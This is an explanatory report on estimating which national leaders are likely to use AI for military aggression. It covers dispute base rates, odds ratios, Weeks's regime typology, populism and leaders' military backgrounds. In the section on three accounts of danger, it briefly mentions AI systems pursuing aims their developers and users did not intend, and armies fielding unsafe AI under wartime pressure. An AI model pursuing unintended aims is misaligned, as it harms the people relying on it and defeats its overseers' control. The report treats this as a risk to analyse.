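# Which kinds of national leaders are likely to use AI for aggressive military ends

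## What is being judged, and how often leaders start conflicts

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to pick targets, plan operations, steer drones and break into computer networks. Anyone who supplies that technology, licenses its export or negotiates limits on it has to judge how likely a given country's leader is to use it to attack or threaten another state. There is hardly any data on that exact question, but political scientists have spent decades studying a related one, which leaders start international conflicts, and they have records of more than two thousand leaders since 1875.

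### Aggression and coercion

AI-enabled aggression means starting or widening an attack on another state in which AI does a substantial part of the planning, targeting, cyber work or fighting. For example, a government might open a war with missile strikes on its neighbour's airfields, using software to choose most of the aim points and put them in order. This counts even if an officer approves every strike. AI-enabled coercion means using military power that depends on AI to threaten another state into giving way. The same government might station several thousand autonomous drones near the border and threaten to launch them unless the neighbour cancels a treaty. Coercion can work without any deaths, and counts of battle deaths leave out such cases.

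Neither definition covers defence, so a state that uses the same targeting software against an invading army is not an aggressor. Repression at home is also excluded. A ruler who tracks dissidents with face recognition may do enormous harm, but can do so for decades without threatening a neighbour. Governments that strike first and call it self-defence are harder to classify. Researchers mostly record who moved first and disregard the justification. This rule is crude because it doesn't distinguish a leader who struck first for good reasons from one who did it to seize a province.

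There are too few cases of leaders using AI for aggressive military ends, and they are too recent, to show which kinds of leaders are likely to do it. Militaries hide what their software does, and an outsider can seldom tell whether a program or a staff officer chose a given target. The big datasets on leaders and disputes all end between 2004 and 2015, before most of the relevant technology existed. So the judgement has to start from which leaders start conflicts in general, and then be corrected for AI.

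That substitution works reasonably well once an army routinely uses AI for planning and targeting, because nearly every attack it launches is then AI-enabled, and predicting who will use AI aggressively amounts to predicting who will attack. It works much less well for a leader who would launch an attack with AI that he would otherwise have thought too risky, because historical rates don't include such leaders.

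### What researchers count

Studies in this area usually measure conflict by counting militarized interstate disputes, cases in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, the long-standing official list, includes only actions aimed explicitly at the other state's government, forces, property or territory. Most of these disputes do not become wars.

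The category is very broad. The International Conflict Data Project's *The Militarized Interstate Events (MIE) Codebook, 1816-2014* (2023), which belongs to a rival set of records, has codes for threats, shows of force, alerts, mobilizations, blockades, seizures, attacks and battles. The data include both the Cuban Missile Crisis and skirmishes that began when goats and mules wandered across a border. None of the codes covers cyber attacks, so a leader who attacked only through computer networks would have no attacks on record.

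Initiation means being the first state in a dispute to threaten, display or use force. When nobody can establish which state was first, coders record a "clash" and list the state with the lower country number first, so a clash between Brazil (140) and Argentina (160) appears under Brazil. The codebook warns users that the order of the names in these entries has no meaning.

Researchers commonly count initiations per leader-year or per directed dyad-year. A leader-year is one leader in one calendar year, so a president who governs from the start of 2001 to the end of 2004 accounts for four. A directed dyad-year is one ordered pair of states in one year, so researchers count India towards Pakistan in 1999 separately from Pakistan towards India. Leader-years are suited to studying whether a leader will start a dispute with anybody, and directed dyad-years to studying whether he will start one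 with a particular neighbour. Rates from the two are not interchangeable. A world of 190 states has almost 36,000 ordered pairs, and most, like Bolivia and Nepal, have nothing to fight about and no way of reaching each other, so the rate per pair is tiny.

The standard source on national leaders is Archigos. Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza describe it in *Introducing Archigos* as a list of the effective leader of each independent state from 1875 to 2004, covering 188 countries. The effective leader is the person who actually held power, so the list includes Rafael Trujillo even for the years between 1938 and 1942 when he was formally out of the Dominican presidency. A later version, on the project's page *Archigos*, runs to the end of 2015. *Introducing the LEAD Dataset* describes LEAD (Leader Experience, Attribute, and Decision), which adds information on the military service, childhood,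 education, family and earlier jobs of over 2,000 of these leaders.

The two competing versions of the dispute records both cover 1816 to 2014. In the International Conflict Data Project's *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook* (2023), Douglas Gibler and Steven Miller explain that they began by correcting the older Correlates of War list, found thousands of errors and eventually released their own. They say, for example, that the older list includes the German attack on Belgium in May 1940 twice, once as a quarrel between the two countries and once as part of the Second World War. This is one side's account of a long and rather bitter exchange. Still, older studies of leaders use the older list, which probably explains some of the disagreement between findings.

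### Reading an odds ratio

Many of these studies report their findings as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose leaders with some trait start a dispute in 6 of every 100 leader-years, and leaders without it in 3 of every 100. The odds are 6/94, or 0.064, with the trait and 3/97, or 0.031, without it. Dividing 0.064 by 0.031 gives an odds ratio of about 2.1, which is close to the twofold difference in the chances themselves.

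For common events, an odds ratio can differ substantially from a plain ratio of chances. A chance of 60 in 100 is twice a chance of 30 in 100, but the odds ratio is 3.5. Starting a dispute is rare enough for most leaders that reading an odds ratio of 2 as "about twice as likely" introduces little error. Statistical tables often print the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, where a coefficient of 0.69 means an odds ratio of 2.

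Any assessment of a leader needs to start with a base rate, because an odds ratio alone doesn't show how large the risk is. An odds ratio of 2 raises a 4 percent chance to 7.7 percent and a 0.2 percent chance to 0.4 percent.

### The base rate for one year

Miles Williams, in *Leaders and War*, estimates the chance that a leader starts at least one conflict in a year, where a threat or a show of force is enough to count. Williams matched leader-years from 1875 to 2004 with the events dataset introduced by Gibler and Miller (2024) in *The Militarized Interstate Events (MIE) dataset, 1816–2014*, assigning each opening move to whoever held office that day. The model controls for the number of land and sea borders, whether the state is a major power, and how long it has gone without a conflict. With these held at their averages, the chance is about 3 percent for the strongest dove in the data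 and about 6 percent for the strongest hawk, where a hawk is a leader more willing than most to use force.

Williams's published code does not remove clashes, so some states in the 3 to 6 percent estimate are counted as initiators only because they have a low country number. The estimate is also for a leader whose state is average in every respect. The average rate across all leaders is higher, because a few powerful states with many neighbours and recent quarrels start a great many disputes.

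Other researchers get much higher numbers. *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders* (Horowitz and Stam, 2012) puts the baseline at 12 percent a year, based on 10,683 observations of 2,124 leaders. Before any statistical adjustment, even the most peaceful category of leader started a dispute in 14 percent of observations. Horowitz and Stam used the older dispute list, and where a leader had several disputes in one year they kept each as a separate observation, which slightly over-represents violent years. Those choices explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

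So the 4 percent used as an illustration below is at the low end. It is a fair starting point for the leader of a middling state that has been at peace for some time. For a major power, or a state recently in a dispute, a figure nearer 12 percent is more sensible, and the assessor should make that adjustment before considering the leader.

### From one year to a term in office

The chance that a leader starts at least one conflict grows with years in office. If the yearly chance is *p* and the years are independent, the chance over *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 4 percent a year, that is about 18 percent over five years (1 − 0.96⁵) and about 56 percent over twenty.

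| Chance in one year | Over two years | Over five years | Over twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 6 percent | 14 percent | 46 percent |
| 4 percent | 8 percent | 18 percent | 56 percent |
| 6 percent | 12 percent | 27 percent | 71 percent |
| 12 percent | 23 percent | 47 percent | 92 percent |

The two-year column describes the typical case, since Goemans and colleagues found a median time in office of 729 days. The mean is 1,523 days, a little over four years, because a minority of rulers stay much longer, with one in twenty lasting more than sixteen years. Length of tenure affects the total risk more than the full range from dove to hawk does. A strong dove who rules for twenty years is more likely to start a conflict (46 percent) than a strong hawk who rules for five (27 percent).

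The independence assumption is the weak point. Williams calls peace "sticky" in *Unchecked Interests*, another chapter on leaders and conflict. A state that has stayed out of disputes for years tends to keep staying out, while a state that was recently in one is more likely to enter another. Horowitz and Stam found that the odds of a leader starting a dispute were about 1.7 times as high if the leader's state had been challenged in the previous five years.

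Such clustering lowers the long-run risk for the average leader. If half of all leaders run a 1 percent risk each year and half run a 7 percent risk, the average is still 4 percent. Over twenty years, the low-risk leaders have an 18 percent chance of starting at least one dispute and the high-risk leaders have a 77 percent chance. The average of those is 47 percent, compared with 56 percent under the simple formula. Because the two groups differ so much, it is worth finding out which kind of leader one is dealing with.

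Leaders who last twenty years are also unusual. Most of them did not have to win a series of fair elections, so a rate based on all leaders may not apply to them. Horowitz and Stam found essentially no relation between how long a leader had already served and the chance that the leader would start a conflict, so there's no obvious reason to raise or lower the yearly rate as a term goes on.

### When the outcome is war

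All of these figures are for disputes of any size, and the figures for wars are much lower. *Project compiles 200 years of conflict data* (2023), the University of Alabama's summary of its own project, gives about 1,900 international confrontations between 1816 and 2014, of which 80 to 90, or 4 to 5 percent, led to wars with more than 1,000 military deaths. If the same share applied to the disputes that a given leader starts, a leader with a 4 percent yearly chance of starting a dispute would have a roughly 0.2 percent yearly chance of starting one that ends in war. Over five years that chance would be about 1 percent, and over twenty years 3 to 4 percent.

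This is a rough estimate. The share surely varies between leaders, and whether a dispute becomes a war depends as much on the target's response as on the initiator's wishes. There are also too few wars for more than simple comparisons. Horowitz and Stam modelled war initiation separately, but for this reason did not try to work out how a leader's background and the type of regime combine to produce wars.

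Aggression short of war can also be worth worrying about. A drone campaign that wrecks a neighbour's power grid, or a threat that makes the neighbour give up an island, can cause far fewer than 1,000 military deaths, the threshold for war. Someone deciding whether to sell targeting software should probably consider both the dispute rate and the war rate, and should say which one a given estimate refers to.

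### Armed conflict now

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program's latest count, summarized in *UCDP* (2026), is 65 active conflicts in 2025 with a state on at least one side, the most since the series began in 1946. Thirteen reached 1,000 battle-related deaths within the year, the program's threshold for a war. Only eight of the 65 were between states. The others were governments fighting rebels inside their own borders (WNYC, *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows*), so most of the conflicts don't bear directly on the question here.

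But eight is also a record. There were two conflicts between states in 2023 and four in 2024, the latter according to *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026), which uses the same data. Definitions matter a good deal with numbers this small. SIPRI's *Global trends in armed conflict* counts six for 2025, up from three, so both series doubled in a year.

These counts should not be used directly to adjust the base rate, because they cover all conflicts in progress, including ones that began years earlier, and leave out the threats and shows of force that make up much of the dispute data. It is also not obvious that a rate from 1875 to 2004 is too low for the present, since that period includes both world wars. The recent counts do show that states still attack one another.

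### Three accounts of the danger, and the steps of an assessment

People who worry about AI and war disagree about where the danger comes from. The leader-centred account is that much of it comes from what particular rulers would choose to do with AI. The structural account is that rivalry, shifting power and the technology itself push states towards conflict whoever leads them. The misalignment account is that the main danger is AI systems pursuing aims their developers and users did not intend.

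The accounts can overlap. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes how the pressure of a war among smaller powers might lead armies to field AI systems before they are safe. Structural pressure would then cause a misalignment problem. The paper considers this path plausible but highly conditional. A base rate for leaders is useful mainly to the extent that the leader-centred account is right. Some scholars think that account is mostly wrong, because another leader would have started the same war under the same conditions.

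Someone assessing a particular leader can go on from the base rate as follows:

1. Adjust the rate for the state's power, borders and recent disputes.
2. Classify the regime by its domestic audience, meaning the people able to punish or remove the leader, such as voters, party elites or officers.
3. Read the leader's life history for experiences that tend to go with starting disputes.
4. Estimate the leader's hawkishness, or general willingness to use force, from traits that an outsider can observe.
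5. Test whether the leader or the situation is doing the work, and how well a profile of this kind predicts anything.
6. Find out what military AI the leader commands and has already used.
7. Work out which restraints on war AI would loosen for this leader.
8. Combine the evidence into one estimate, with its uncertainty attached.
9. Compare that estimate with the dangers from structural pressure and from misaligned AI, and choose safeguards to match.

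## Classifying the regime by who can punish the leader

Once the base rate reflects the state's power, borders and recent disputes, the next step is to establish who, if anyone, could remove the leader for starting a war that goes badly. General Leopoldo Galtieri, who headed Argentina's military government, fell within days of his army's surrender in the Falkland Islands in June 1982. Saddam Hussein suffered a much heavier defeat in the Gulf War of 1991 but ruled Iraq for another twelve years. Both men were dictators, so a classification that only separates dictatorships from democracies would not capture this difference.

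### Weeks's theory

The most widely used account of that difference is Jessica Weeks's *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012). Weeks starts with whether a domestic audience can punish the leader. Many dictators face one, such as a ruling party's politburo or a group of senior generals. These insiders are a threat only if they can act together and the leader controls neither their careers nor the secret police. In a personalist regime he controls both, and no group can reliably remove him. An official who wants him gone has to confide in colleagues, any of whom might do better by reporting the conversation.

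An audience that can punish the leader restrains him only if it dislikes what he is doing, so Weeks also considers its members' views on force. Civilian party officials tend to be sceptical of it. Military officers, because of their background and training, are more inclined to see the status quo as threatening and to think force is necessary and effective. A general who answers to other generals therefore has less to fear from starting a conflict than a party secretary who answers to other party officials.

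Weeks also argues that personalist regimes, where no audience can punish the leader, tend to select ambitious and violent people, because such people are the ones who manage to seize so much power and keep it. It therefore matters little whether the ruler ever served in the military.

Putting the answers together gives four kinds of dictatorship:

- A **machine** is civilian and constrained by an elite. In the Soviet Union after Stalin, Nikita Khrushchev's own colleagues removed him in 1964, and the Cuban Missile Crisis was among their grievances.
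- A **junta** is military and constrained by an elite, as in Argentina from 1976 to 1983.
- A **boss** is a civilian personalist ruler, such as Stalin.
- A **strongman** is a military personalist ruler, such as Idi Amin of Uganda. Amin's troops invaded Tanzania in 1978, and it was the Tanzanian army, not his own officers, that drove him out the next year.

Weeks expected strongmen to start the most disputes, bosses only slightly fewer, juntas fewer again and machines the fewest.

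### How she codes a regime

To avoid relying on her own impressions of each ruler, Weeks built her measure from yes-or-no answers that Barbara Geddes, a specialist on dictatorships, had already collected. Eight of the items form a personalism index. They include whether the leader personally controls the security forces, whether high office depends on his favour, and whether country specialists regard the ruling council as a rubber stamp. Five others form a militarism index, including whether the leader is or was a senior officer and whether officers hold cabinet posts unrelated to defence.

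The personalist index is the share of answers that point towards personal rule, the military index is the share that point towards military rule, and a cutoff of 0.5 on each divides the types. A regime with six personalist answers out of eight and one military answer out of five scores 0.75 and 0.2, so its ruler is a boss. If only two of the eight answers were personalist, it would score 0.25 on the personalist index and count as a machine.

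These items cover appointments, policing and cabinet seats, not how the regime behaves abroad. If the index counted aggression as a sign of personal rule, the theory would be true by definition. Some circularity may remain, because specialists who have watched a dictator launch a reckless war probably find it easier to believe that nobody around him could say no.

### What the test found

Weeks tested the theory on data from 1946 to 1999. Her basic model estimates whether one state initiated a militarized dispute against another, using 901,540 directed dyad-years. Fuller models also control for factors that affect conflict regardless of who rules, such as the two states' military capabilities, alliances and whether they share a border. The odds ratios compare each type of dictatorship with democracies.

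With all the controls in place, the ratios are 2.3 for strongmen, 1.9 for bosses, 1.7 for juntas and 0.6 for machines (from coefficients of about 0.83, 0.64, 0.53 and −0.51). Weeks predicted this order. She is cautious about machines, concluding only that civilian regimes with powerful elite audiences are no more belligerent overall than democracies.

She also ran a stricter version that compares each pair of states only with itself at other times. For instance, it tests whether Iraq started more disputes with Iran after Saddam Hussein took over than before. The ratios in this version are 1.3 for strongmen, 1.4 for bosses, 1.6 for juntas and 0.8 for machines, and the ratio for machines is no longer statistically distinguishable from 1.

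The table applies both sets of ratios to a democracy with a 4 percent chance of starting a dispute in a year. The results are approximate, because Weeks's ratios apply to pairs of states, while the 4 percent covers all of a leader's possible targets combined. But disputes are rare enough that doubling the odds for every possible target roughly doubles the total chance.

| Regime | Odds ratio, all pairs compared | Yearly chance | Odds ratio, within pairs over time | Yearly chance |
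|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy (baseline) | 1 | 4.0 percent | 1 | 4.0 percent |
| Strongman | 2.3 | 8.7 percent | 1.3 | 5.1 percent |
| Boss | 1.9 | 7.3 percent | 1.4 | 5.5 percent |
| Junta | 1.7 | 6.6 percent | 1.6 | 6.3 percent |
| Machine | 0.6 | 2.4 percent | 0.8 | 3.2 percent |

The strongman's extra odds fall from 130 percent to 30 percent, which has two possible explanations. One is that the first set of ratios was too high. If strongmen tend to rule countries with bad borders and old enemies, then comparing Amin's Uganda with Denmark attributes to Amin some of the conflict that Uganda's location caused. Comparing a pair of countries with itself over time removes the effect of everything about the pair that stays the same, including geography and history.

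The other reason is that the stricter test discards most of the evidence. Nearly all pairs never had a dispute, so they provide no evidence about which regime made disputes more likely. Countries that kept the same type of regime throughout also add almost nothing, even clear examples of a type such as North Korea. The estimate then depends on a limited number of regime changes, and any mistake in dating or coding one of them pulls the ratio towards 1.

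The true values probably lie between the two columns. An assessor who wants a single multiplier for a personalist ruler could reasonably use about 1.6, and quoting only the 2.3 would probably overstate it. The predicted order also fails in the stricter test, where juntas come out highest. The gaps between 1.3, 1.4 and 1.6 are too small to support a new ranking, but they give little support to the predicted one.

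### Other explanations for the same pattern

Several scholars accept that dictatorships differ but give other reasons for it, and their reasons lead to different judgements about particular leaders.

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate, of size *S*, is everyone with a formal role in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size *W*, is the subset whose support the leader needs. If a backer deserts and the leader falls, the backer's chance of a place in the next coalition is roughly *W*/*S*. In a party state with 100,000 members and a coalition of 500, that chance is 0.5%, so backers stay loyal even to a leader who loses a war. In a junta where the leader needs 20 of 60 officers, it is one in three, so backers are less loyal.

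Coalition size also affects how a leader wins support. A leader who needs 500 people can give each of them a mansion, but one who needs 30 million voters has to offer policies that benefit everybody, including success in war. Leaders with large coalitions therefore pick wars they expect to win and put more effort into winning them, which gives them no reason to spare a weak opponent.

Selectorate theory and Weeks's theory make different predictions about machines. On a plain reading of selectorate theory, a large party with a small ruling group should have very loyal backers and a leader free to gamble, much like a boss. Weeks's ratio of 0.6 suggests the opposite. Her explanation is that the leader's freedom depends on whether the few people at the top can organize against the leader, which the ratio of coalition to selectorate doesn't measure.

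Brian Lai and Dan Slater, in *Institutions of the Offensive* (2006), focus on how securely a regime controls society. A government with a strong ruling party has what they call infrastructural power, the ability to monitor the population, settle disputes among its elite and mobilize support. Military governments usually lack such a party and rely on the army to keep control. This makes them less secure and gives them more reason to rally the country with a foreign quarrel. On this view, strongmen and juntas should both be dangerous, bosses and machines should both be safer, and how tightly the elite constrains the leader should make little difference. Weeks doubts that domestic crises severe enough to tempt a ruler into such a diversion happen often enough to explain a difference that shows up year after year.

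*Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), by Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans, presents evidence that leaders at high risk of violent removal, by a coup or a revolt, start more conflicts than leaders who expect an ordinary exit, such as losing an election. Suppose a ruler thinks he has a 40 percent chance of being overthrown and killed if he stays at peace. A war that he has a 60 percent chance of winning leaves him no worse off if he would be safe after a victory and killed after a defeat. For a ruler who puts the danger at 10 percent, the same war would raise it to 40 percent. A war can also reduce the danger more directly, by sending restless troops to a distant front.

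Alexandre Debs and Goemans (2010) made a related argument in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*. They found that military dictators and monarchs tend to meet worse fates after losing power than civilian dictators do, and therefore try harder to stay in office and are less willing to make peaceful bargains. Their results concern involvement in war, however, not who started it.

The Falklands case doesn't help us choose between these accounts, because Argentina's rulers were military officers who had no mass party and had reason to fear one another. A better test is a civilian ruler with a powerful party, total control of appointments and no plausible rival, such as Kim Il Sung in North Korea. Weeks would rate him dangerous because nobody could stop him. Lai and Slater would expect less aggression from him because the party kept him secure, and Chiozza and Goemans would, on the whole,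 also expect less. This disagreement matters most in practice for an assessor, because people worry about well-entrenched rulers like him having access to advanced military AI.

Earlier researchers had noticed that states tend to get into more conflicts after a revolution. *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict* (2015), by Jeff Colgan and Weeks, found that revolutions ending in personalist rule account for most of this increase. Revolutions bring risk-takers to power, often former rebels, and how much conflict follows depends on whether the new institutions leave anyone able to restrain them. The increase is much smaller when the revolutionary movement governs through a committee that can outvote its leader. A revolutionary origin alone is therefore a weaker sign of aggression than it seems, and an assessor should find out whether the movement kept a leadership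 that could overrule one man.

### Bad borders as a cause of military rule

A more serious objection is that military rule and aggression may have a common cause. Nam Kyu Kim argues in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?* (2016) that a state whose neighbour claims part of its land builds a large army with money, autonomy and cohesion. The government dares not weaken this army, because the usual precautions against a coup, such as promoting officers for loyalty, also make an army worse at fighting. Such an army is well placed to take over, but the claim on the state's land would produce disputes with the neighbour whoever governed.

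Kim found that rule by a military institution, unlike other kinds of dictatorship, is more likely to emerge and to last in states that face territorial threats from neighbouring rivals. He also found some evidence that military dictatorships start more disputes than civilian party regimes, but the association disappeared once he controlled for territorial rivalry.

The result held when he counted only disputes in which a state used force, when he switched to a separate dataset of international crises, and when he studied single states instead of pairs. When he left out the control for rivalry and split disputes by subject, military regimes looked aggressive only in disputes over territory, as one would expect if territory, rather than military rule, explained the aggression.

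This is hard to square with the 1.6 that Weeks obtained for juntas by comparing the same pairs over time. Kim also ran comparisons that account for each pair's fixed characteristics, and in those, civilian dictatorships looked, if anything, more conflict-prone than military ones. The most likely explanation is that rivalries begin and end. Comparing a pair with itself removes only the effects of its permanent features. If a border dispute intensifies in one decade and fades in the next, and the army takes power while it is intense, the junta will appear to have caused the conflict. Weeks and Kim also used different regime data, which could account for part of the gap.

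Kim's results support the other half of Weeks's theory much better. He found that civilian personalist regimes were the most belligerent of all, and he concludes that domestic constraints on the leader do matter. This also counts against Lai and Slater, who expected the leaders of such regimes to be among the safer dictators. Monarchies were the most peaceful. That seems to conflict with Debs and Goemans, who found that monarchs are unusually likely to be in wars, but a monarchy can be in a war because another state attacked it.

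A simple count in *The Initiation of Interstate Armed Conflicts and Military Rule* (Mukhametov, 2026) gives some support to the same conclusion. Of 38 interstate conflicts between 1946 and 2007, autocracies started more than democracies, but military governments did not start the most among autocracies. The sample is small, and the count doesn't adjust for how many regimes of each type existed or where they were, so it adds only a little to Kim's evidence.

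Personalist rule justifies a meaningful increase in the estimated risk, but military rule justifies little or none. If an assessor has already raised the base rate because a state has a live territorial dispute, raising it again because generals are in charge would count the same risk twice.

### What the democratic peace does and does not claim

The best-known finding about regimes and war is the democratic peace, which holds that democracies very rarely go to war with each other. That finding has strong support, but people often overstate it to mean that democracies are peaceful in general. Researchers have long disagreed over whether democracies are any more peaceful than other states in their dealings with non-democracies.

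Democracies do start wars. Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt in 1956, and the United States and Britain led the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Democracies also have militarized disputes with one another that stop short of war. In the 1970s, British warships and Icelandic patrol boats rammed each other over fishing rights, although both countries were NATO members. The 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan, both under elected governments, may be an exception to the rule that democracies do not fight wars with one another, depending partly on how democratic one thinks Pakistan was at the time.

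The cause is also in dispute. One explanation is that voters suffer from wars and can vote out leaders who start them. Another is that democracies can make more believable promises to each other. Kim draws on a third, the "territorial peace" theory of Douglas Gibler, one of the compilers of the newer dispute records. Gibler argues that settled borders come before democracy. A state with no dispute over land doesn't need a huge army or concentrated power, so it can become democratic more easily, and it also has less to fight about. This is Kim's argument about juntas in reverse. If Gibler is right, being a democracy should count less in favor of a state with a bitter border dispute than the simple statistics suggest.

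Voters are also an unreliable audience because they usually judge a war after it has begun, and they may approve of it. American voters re-elected George W. Bush in November 2004, twenty months after the invasion of Iraq. Legislatures can act sooner, but American presidents of both parties have ordered air strikes without a vote in Congress, as Barack Obama did in Libya in 2011 and Donald Trump did in Syria in 2017.

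An assessor should therefore ask who the target would be. If both states are well-established democracies, war is very unlikely, though threats and skirmishes are still possible. If the target is a dictatorship, the democratic peace gives no reason to estimate a risk below the ordinary rate for a democracy, which can be high for a powerful state with many commitments abroad. In Weeks's results, machine regimes are no more likely than democracies to start conflicts.

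### Populist governments

Weeks's scheme puts all democracies in one category, although their leaders differ a good deal. Recent research has focused on populists, politicians who claim to speak for the real people against a corrupt elite.

*Populist Governments Threaten and Use More Military Force* (Blizovsky 2026), an article on the Israeli science site Hayadan, describes a study of almost fifty years of international relations by researchers in Israel and Turkey. According to the article, the study found that populist governments threaten and use military force more than other governments do, and that the effect is strongest when they are also authoritarian. The study is probably a later version of *Assessing Populist Belligerence*, a working paper by Ariel Zellman, Daniel Wajner, Özgür Özdamar and Carmela Lutmar listed in Zellman (2024). For now, the finding is a reason to look more closely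 at populist leaders, but it is not a sufficient basis for a numerical risk multiplier.

Another large study gives more reason for caution because it points to a different kind of regime. Minnie Joo, Brandon Bolte, Nguyen Huynh, Vineeta Yadav and Bumba Mukherjee studied populist leaders worldwide from 1886 to 2014. According to the summary in Peace Science Digest, they found that right-wing populists are significantly more likely to start militarized disputes, but only in participatory democracies, which have a strong civil society and give citizens real access to politics.

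In their explanation, the pressure comes from the audience. A right-wing populist tells a story of national victimhood, blames elites for the country's decline and promises revenge on outsiders. In survey experiments in India and Japan, Joo and colleagues found that such rhetoric raised support for military force. Where civil society is active, organized groups convey that support to the leader, who then has to act on the threats or look weak. A populist dictator can make the same threats without acting, because nobody can hold him to them.

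A co-author, writing for the University of Illinois Springfield, names Benjamin Netanyahu, Donald Trump, Narendra Modi and Rodrigo Duterte as leaders whose rhetoric fits the description. The comparison is based on how they talk, not on a finding about what each of them did. The data end in 2014, before Trump or Duterte took office.

The two studies may contradict each other less than they seem to. One covers populists in general, while the other covers only right-wing populists, over a period almost three times as long. A government can also be both "participatory" and "authoritarian". It can have mass rallies, busy civic groups and real elections while its leader takes over the courts and fills the army command with loyalists.

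Case studies suggest that populist leaders may be dangerous when they both use a dispute heavily to mobilize supporters at home and take personal control of the decisions. Destradi and Plagemann compared populist governments with their non-populist predecessors in Bolivia, India and the Philippines, following two bilateral disputes in each country and drawing on 71 expert interviews. Populists escalated disputes when both conditions were present. Where both were weak, foreign policy did not become more confrontational.

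This fits Weeks's theory, which considers both whether an audience can punish the leader and what that audience wants. A leader can change what voters want by persuading them that force is justified, and elections then do little to restrain him. For an elected leader, it is more useful to check how far he has staked his popularity on a particular foreign dispute, and whether he has sidelined the foreign ministry and the general staff in handling it, than to debate whether he is a "populist".

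### Regimes that change

All of this depends on knowing what type of regime a country has today, but the published codings are often out of date because regimes change and their labels aren't updated.

China shows the problem most clearly. Weeks classifies post-Mao China as a machine, and the Geddes, Wright and Frantz dataset, a standard classification of dictatorships, lists it as party-based throughout. But the dataset ends in 2010, before the National People's Congress abolished the presidency's two-term limit in 2018 and Xi Jinping began a third term as party leader in 2022. Susan Shirk, a specialist on Chinese politics, subtitled a 2018 article *The Return to Personalistic Rule*. Others point out that the party's institutions still exist and might matter again in a crisis.

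The choice of label changes the estimate a great deal. Under Weeks's main ratios in the table above, the rate is 2.4 percent a year for a machine and 7.3 percent for a boss. When the label is uncertain, it is better to average the two rates, weighted by how likely each type is, than to choose one. An assessor who thinks the two equally likely gets 4.9 percent, and one who puts the chance of a boss at three in four gets 6.1 percent. The label matters less, but still matters, under the more conservative ratios from within pairs, which give 3.2 percent for a machine and 5.5 percent for a boss.

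Russia is easier to classify. The same dataset codes it as personalist from 1993, and the Varieties of Democracy project, which scores countries every year with the help of several thousand experts, classed it as an electoral autocracy for 2024, meaning that it holds multiparty elections that are not free or fair. It is debatable whether Vladimir Putin, a former intelligence officer, is a boss or a strongman, but the choice makes little difference because the ratios for the two are close and Kim's results suggest ignoring the military dimension.

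The United States raises the question of how much a democracy can change before it no longer fits the category. Varieties of Democracy classed it as a liberal democracy for 2024. The Polity project, an older scoring system that runs from −10 to 10 and treats 6 as the threshold for democracy, gave it a 5 for 2020 and an 8 for 2021. The country's tendency to start disputes almost certainly did not rise and fall with those scores, which shows how much a cutoff can exaggerate a small change. Weeks's indices have the same weakness. If a regime goes from three personalist answers out of eight to five, its classification changes from machine to boss and its odds ratio triples.

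Weeks's items are still useful without the cutoff. An outsider can check each year, in a democracy as well as a dictatorship, whether the leader personally controls the security forces, chooses the top officials himself and has replaced independent commanders with his own people. A series of changes toward personal control is a warning that may come years before any dataset reclassifies the country. These checks should also cover the officers and officials who carry out orders, since their reluctance can restrain a leader nobody can remove, at least until AI can do their work.

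## Reading the leader's life history

A few hundred votes in Florida decided the 2000 American presidential election. The country's institutions, armed forces and enemies would have been the same whoever won, but the result put George W. Bush rather than Al Gore in charge of the response to the September 11 attacks, including the invasion of Iraq. Ellis, Stam and Horowitz (2016) use this example in *What Motivates Leaders To Go To War?* to argue that scholars have neglected leaders. Nobody can know what Gore would have done, but if two people could hold the same office and decide differently about force, an assessor needs evidence about the person as well as the regime. The easiest evidence to get is what the leader did before taking office.

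### Why early experience might matter

In an interview for Virginia Magazine's *Fight or Flight*, Allan Stam explains that psychologists think personality is most malleable in adolescence, so intense experiences at that age can have lasting effects. Stam is interested in disinhibition. Most people won't drive at 100 miles an hour even on a straight, empty road at night, but a few see no police and accelerate. Stam and his colleagues assumed that whatever predicts this behaviour in ordinary young adults also predicts it in future national leaders.

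It is a big assumption that leaders' earlier lives affect their decisions about war, since leaders have advisers and usually some time to think. But researchers can test it, because public records show whether a leader served in the army, lost a parent, joined a rebellion or practised law. These experiences also came before the leader took office, so conflicts the leader later started can't have caused them.

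A leader's past experiences can share a cause with later conflicts. A country with hostile neighbours drafts more of its young men and gets into more disputes, so its leaders will tend to be veterans who start disputes even if military service had no effect on their attitudes. Large studies are also limited to what is easy to code. The LEAD dataset has entries for leaders' wealth, social status and health, but its creators left these out of their models, partly because such entries are so subjective.

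### Soldiers who never fought

In 2014, Horowitz and Stam published the final version of their study, which covered more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004. They found that former rebels and leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat were the most likely to start both disputes and wars.

Their explanation for the first group is mainly socialization. Military service makes force familiar and brings comradeship and ceremony, but only those who go into battle risk dying there. Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany is a standard example of a leader who served in the military but never fought in battle.

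Combat makes leaders more cautious in some states, but Horowitz and Stam found that combat experience goes with more conflict in severe autocracies and where civilians have little control over the armed forces. Selection may explain this. Where soldiers can seize power, the veterans who reach the top are likely to be those who were ambitious and good at using force, whereas veterans in a democracy have to win votes.

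*Why Leaders Fight*, the follow-up book by Horowitz, Stam and Ellis (2015), models which leaders start disputes. *Three Essays on Decisions to Use Military Force* (Wharton 2018) reports the book's coefficients as 0.709 for service without combat and 0.414 for service with combat, or odds ratios of about 2.0 and 1.5 compared with leaders who never served. In this model, veterans who fought start more disputes than civilians do, but fewer than veterans who never fought.

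Doubling the base rate for a non-combat veteran overstates the risk, because the base rate is an average that already includes veterans. Suppose that 60 in 100 leaders never served, 20 served without combat and 20 fought, and that the base rate is 4 percent a year. The odds ratios then imply a yearly chance of about 3.1 percent for leaders who never served, 6.1 percent for non-combat veterans and 4.6 percent for combat veterans. The chance for a non-combat veteran is therefore about 1.5 times the base rate.

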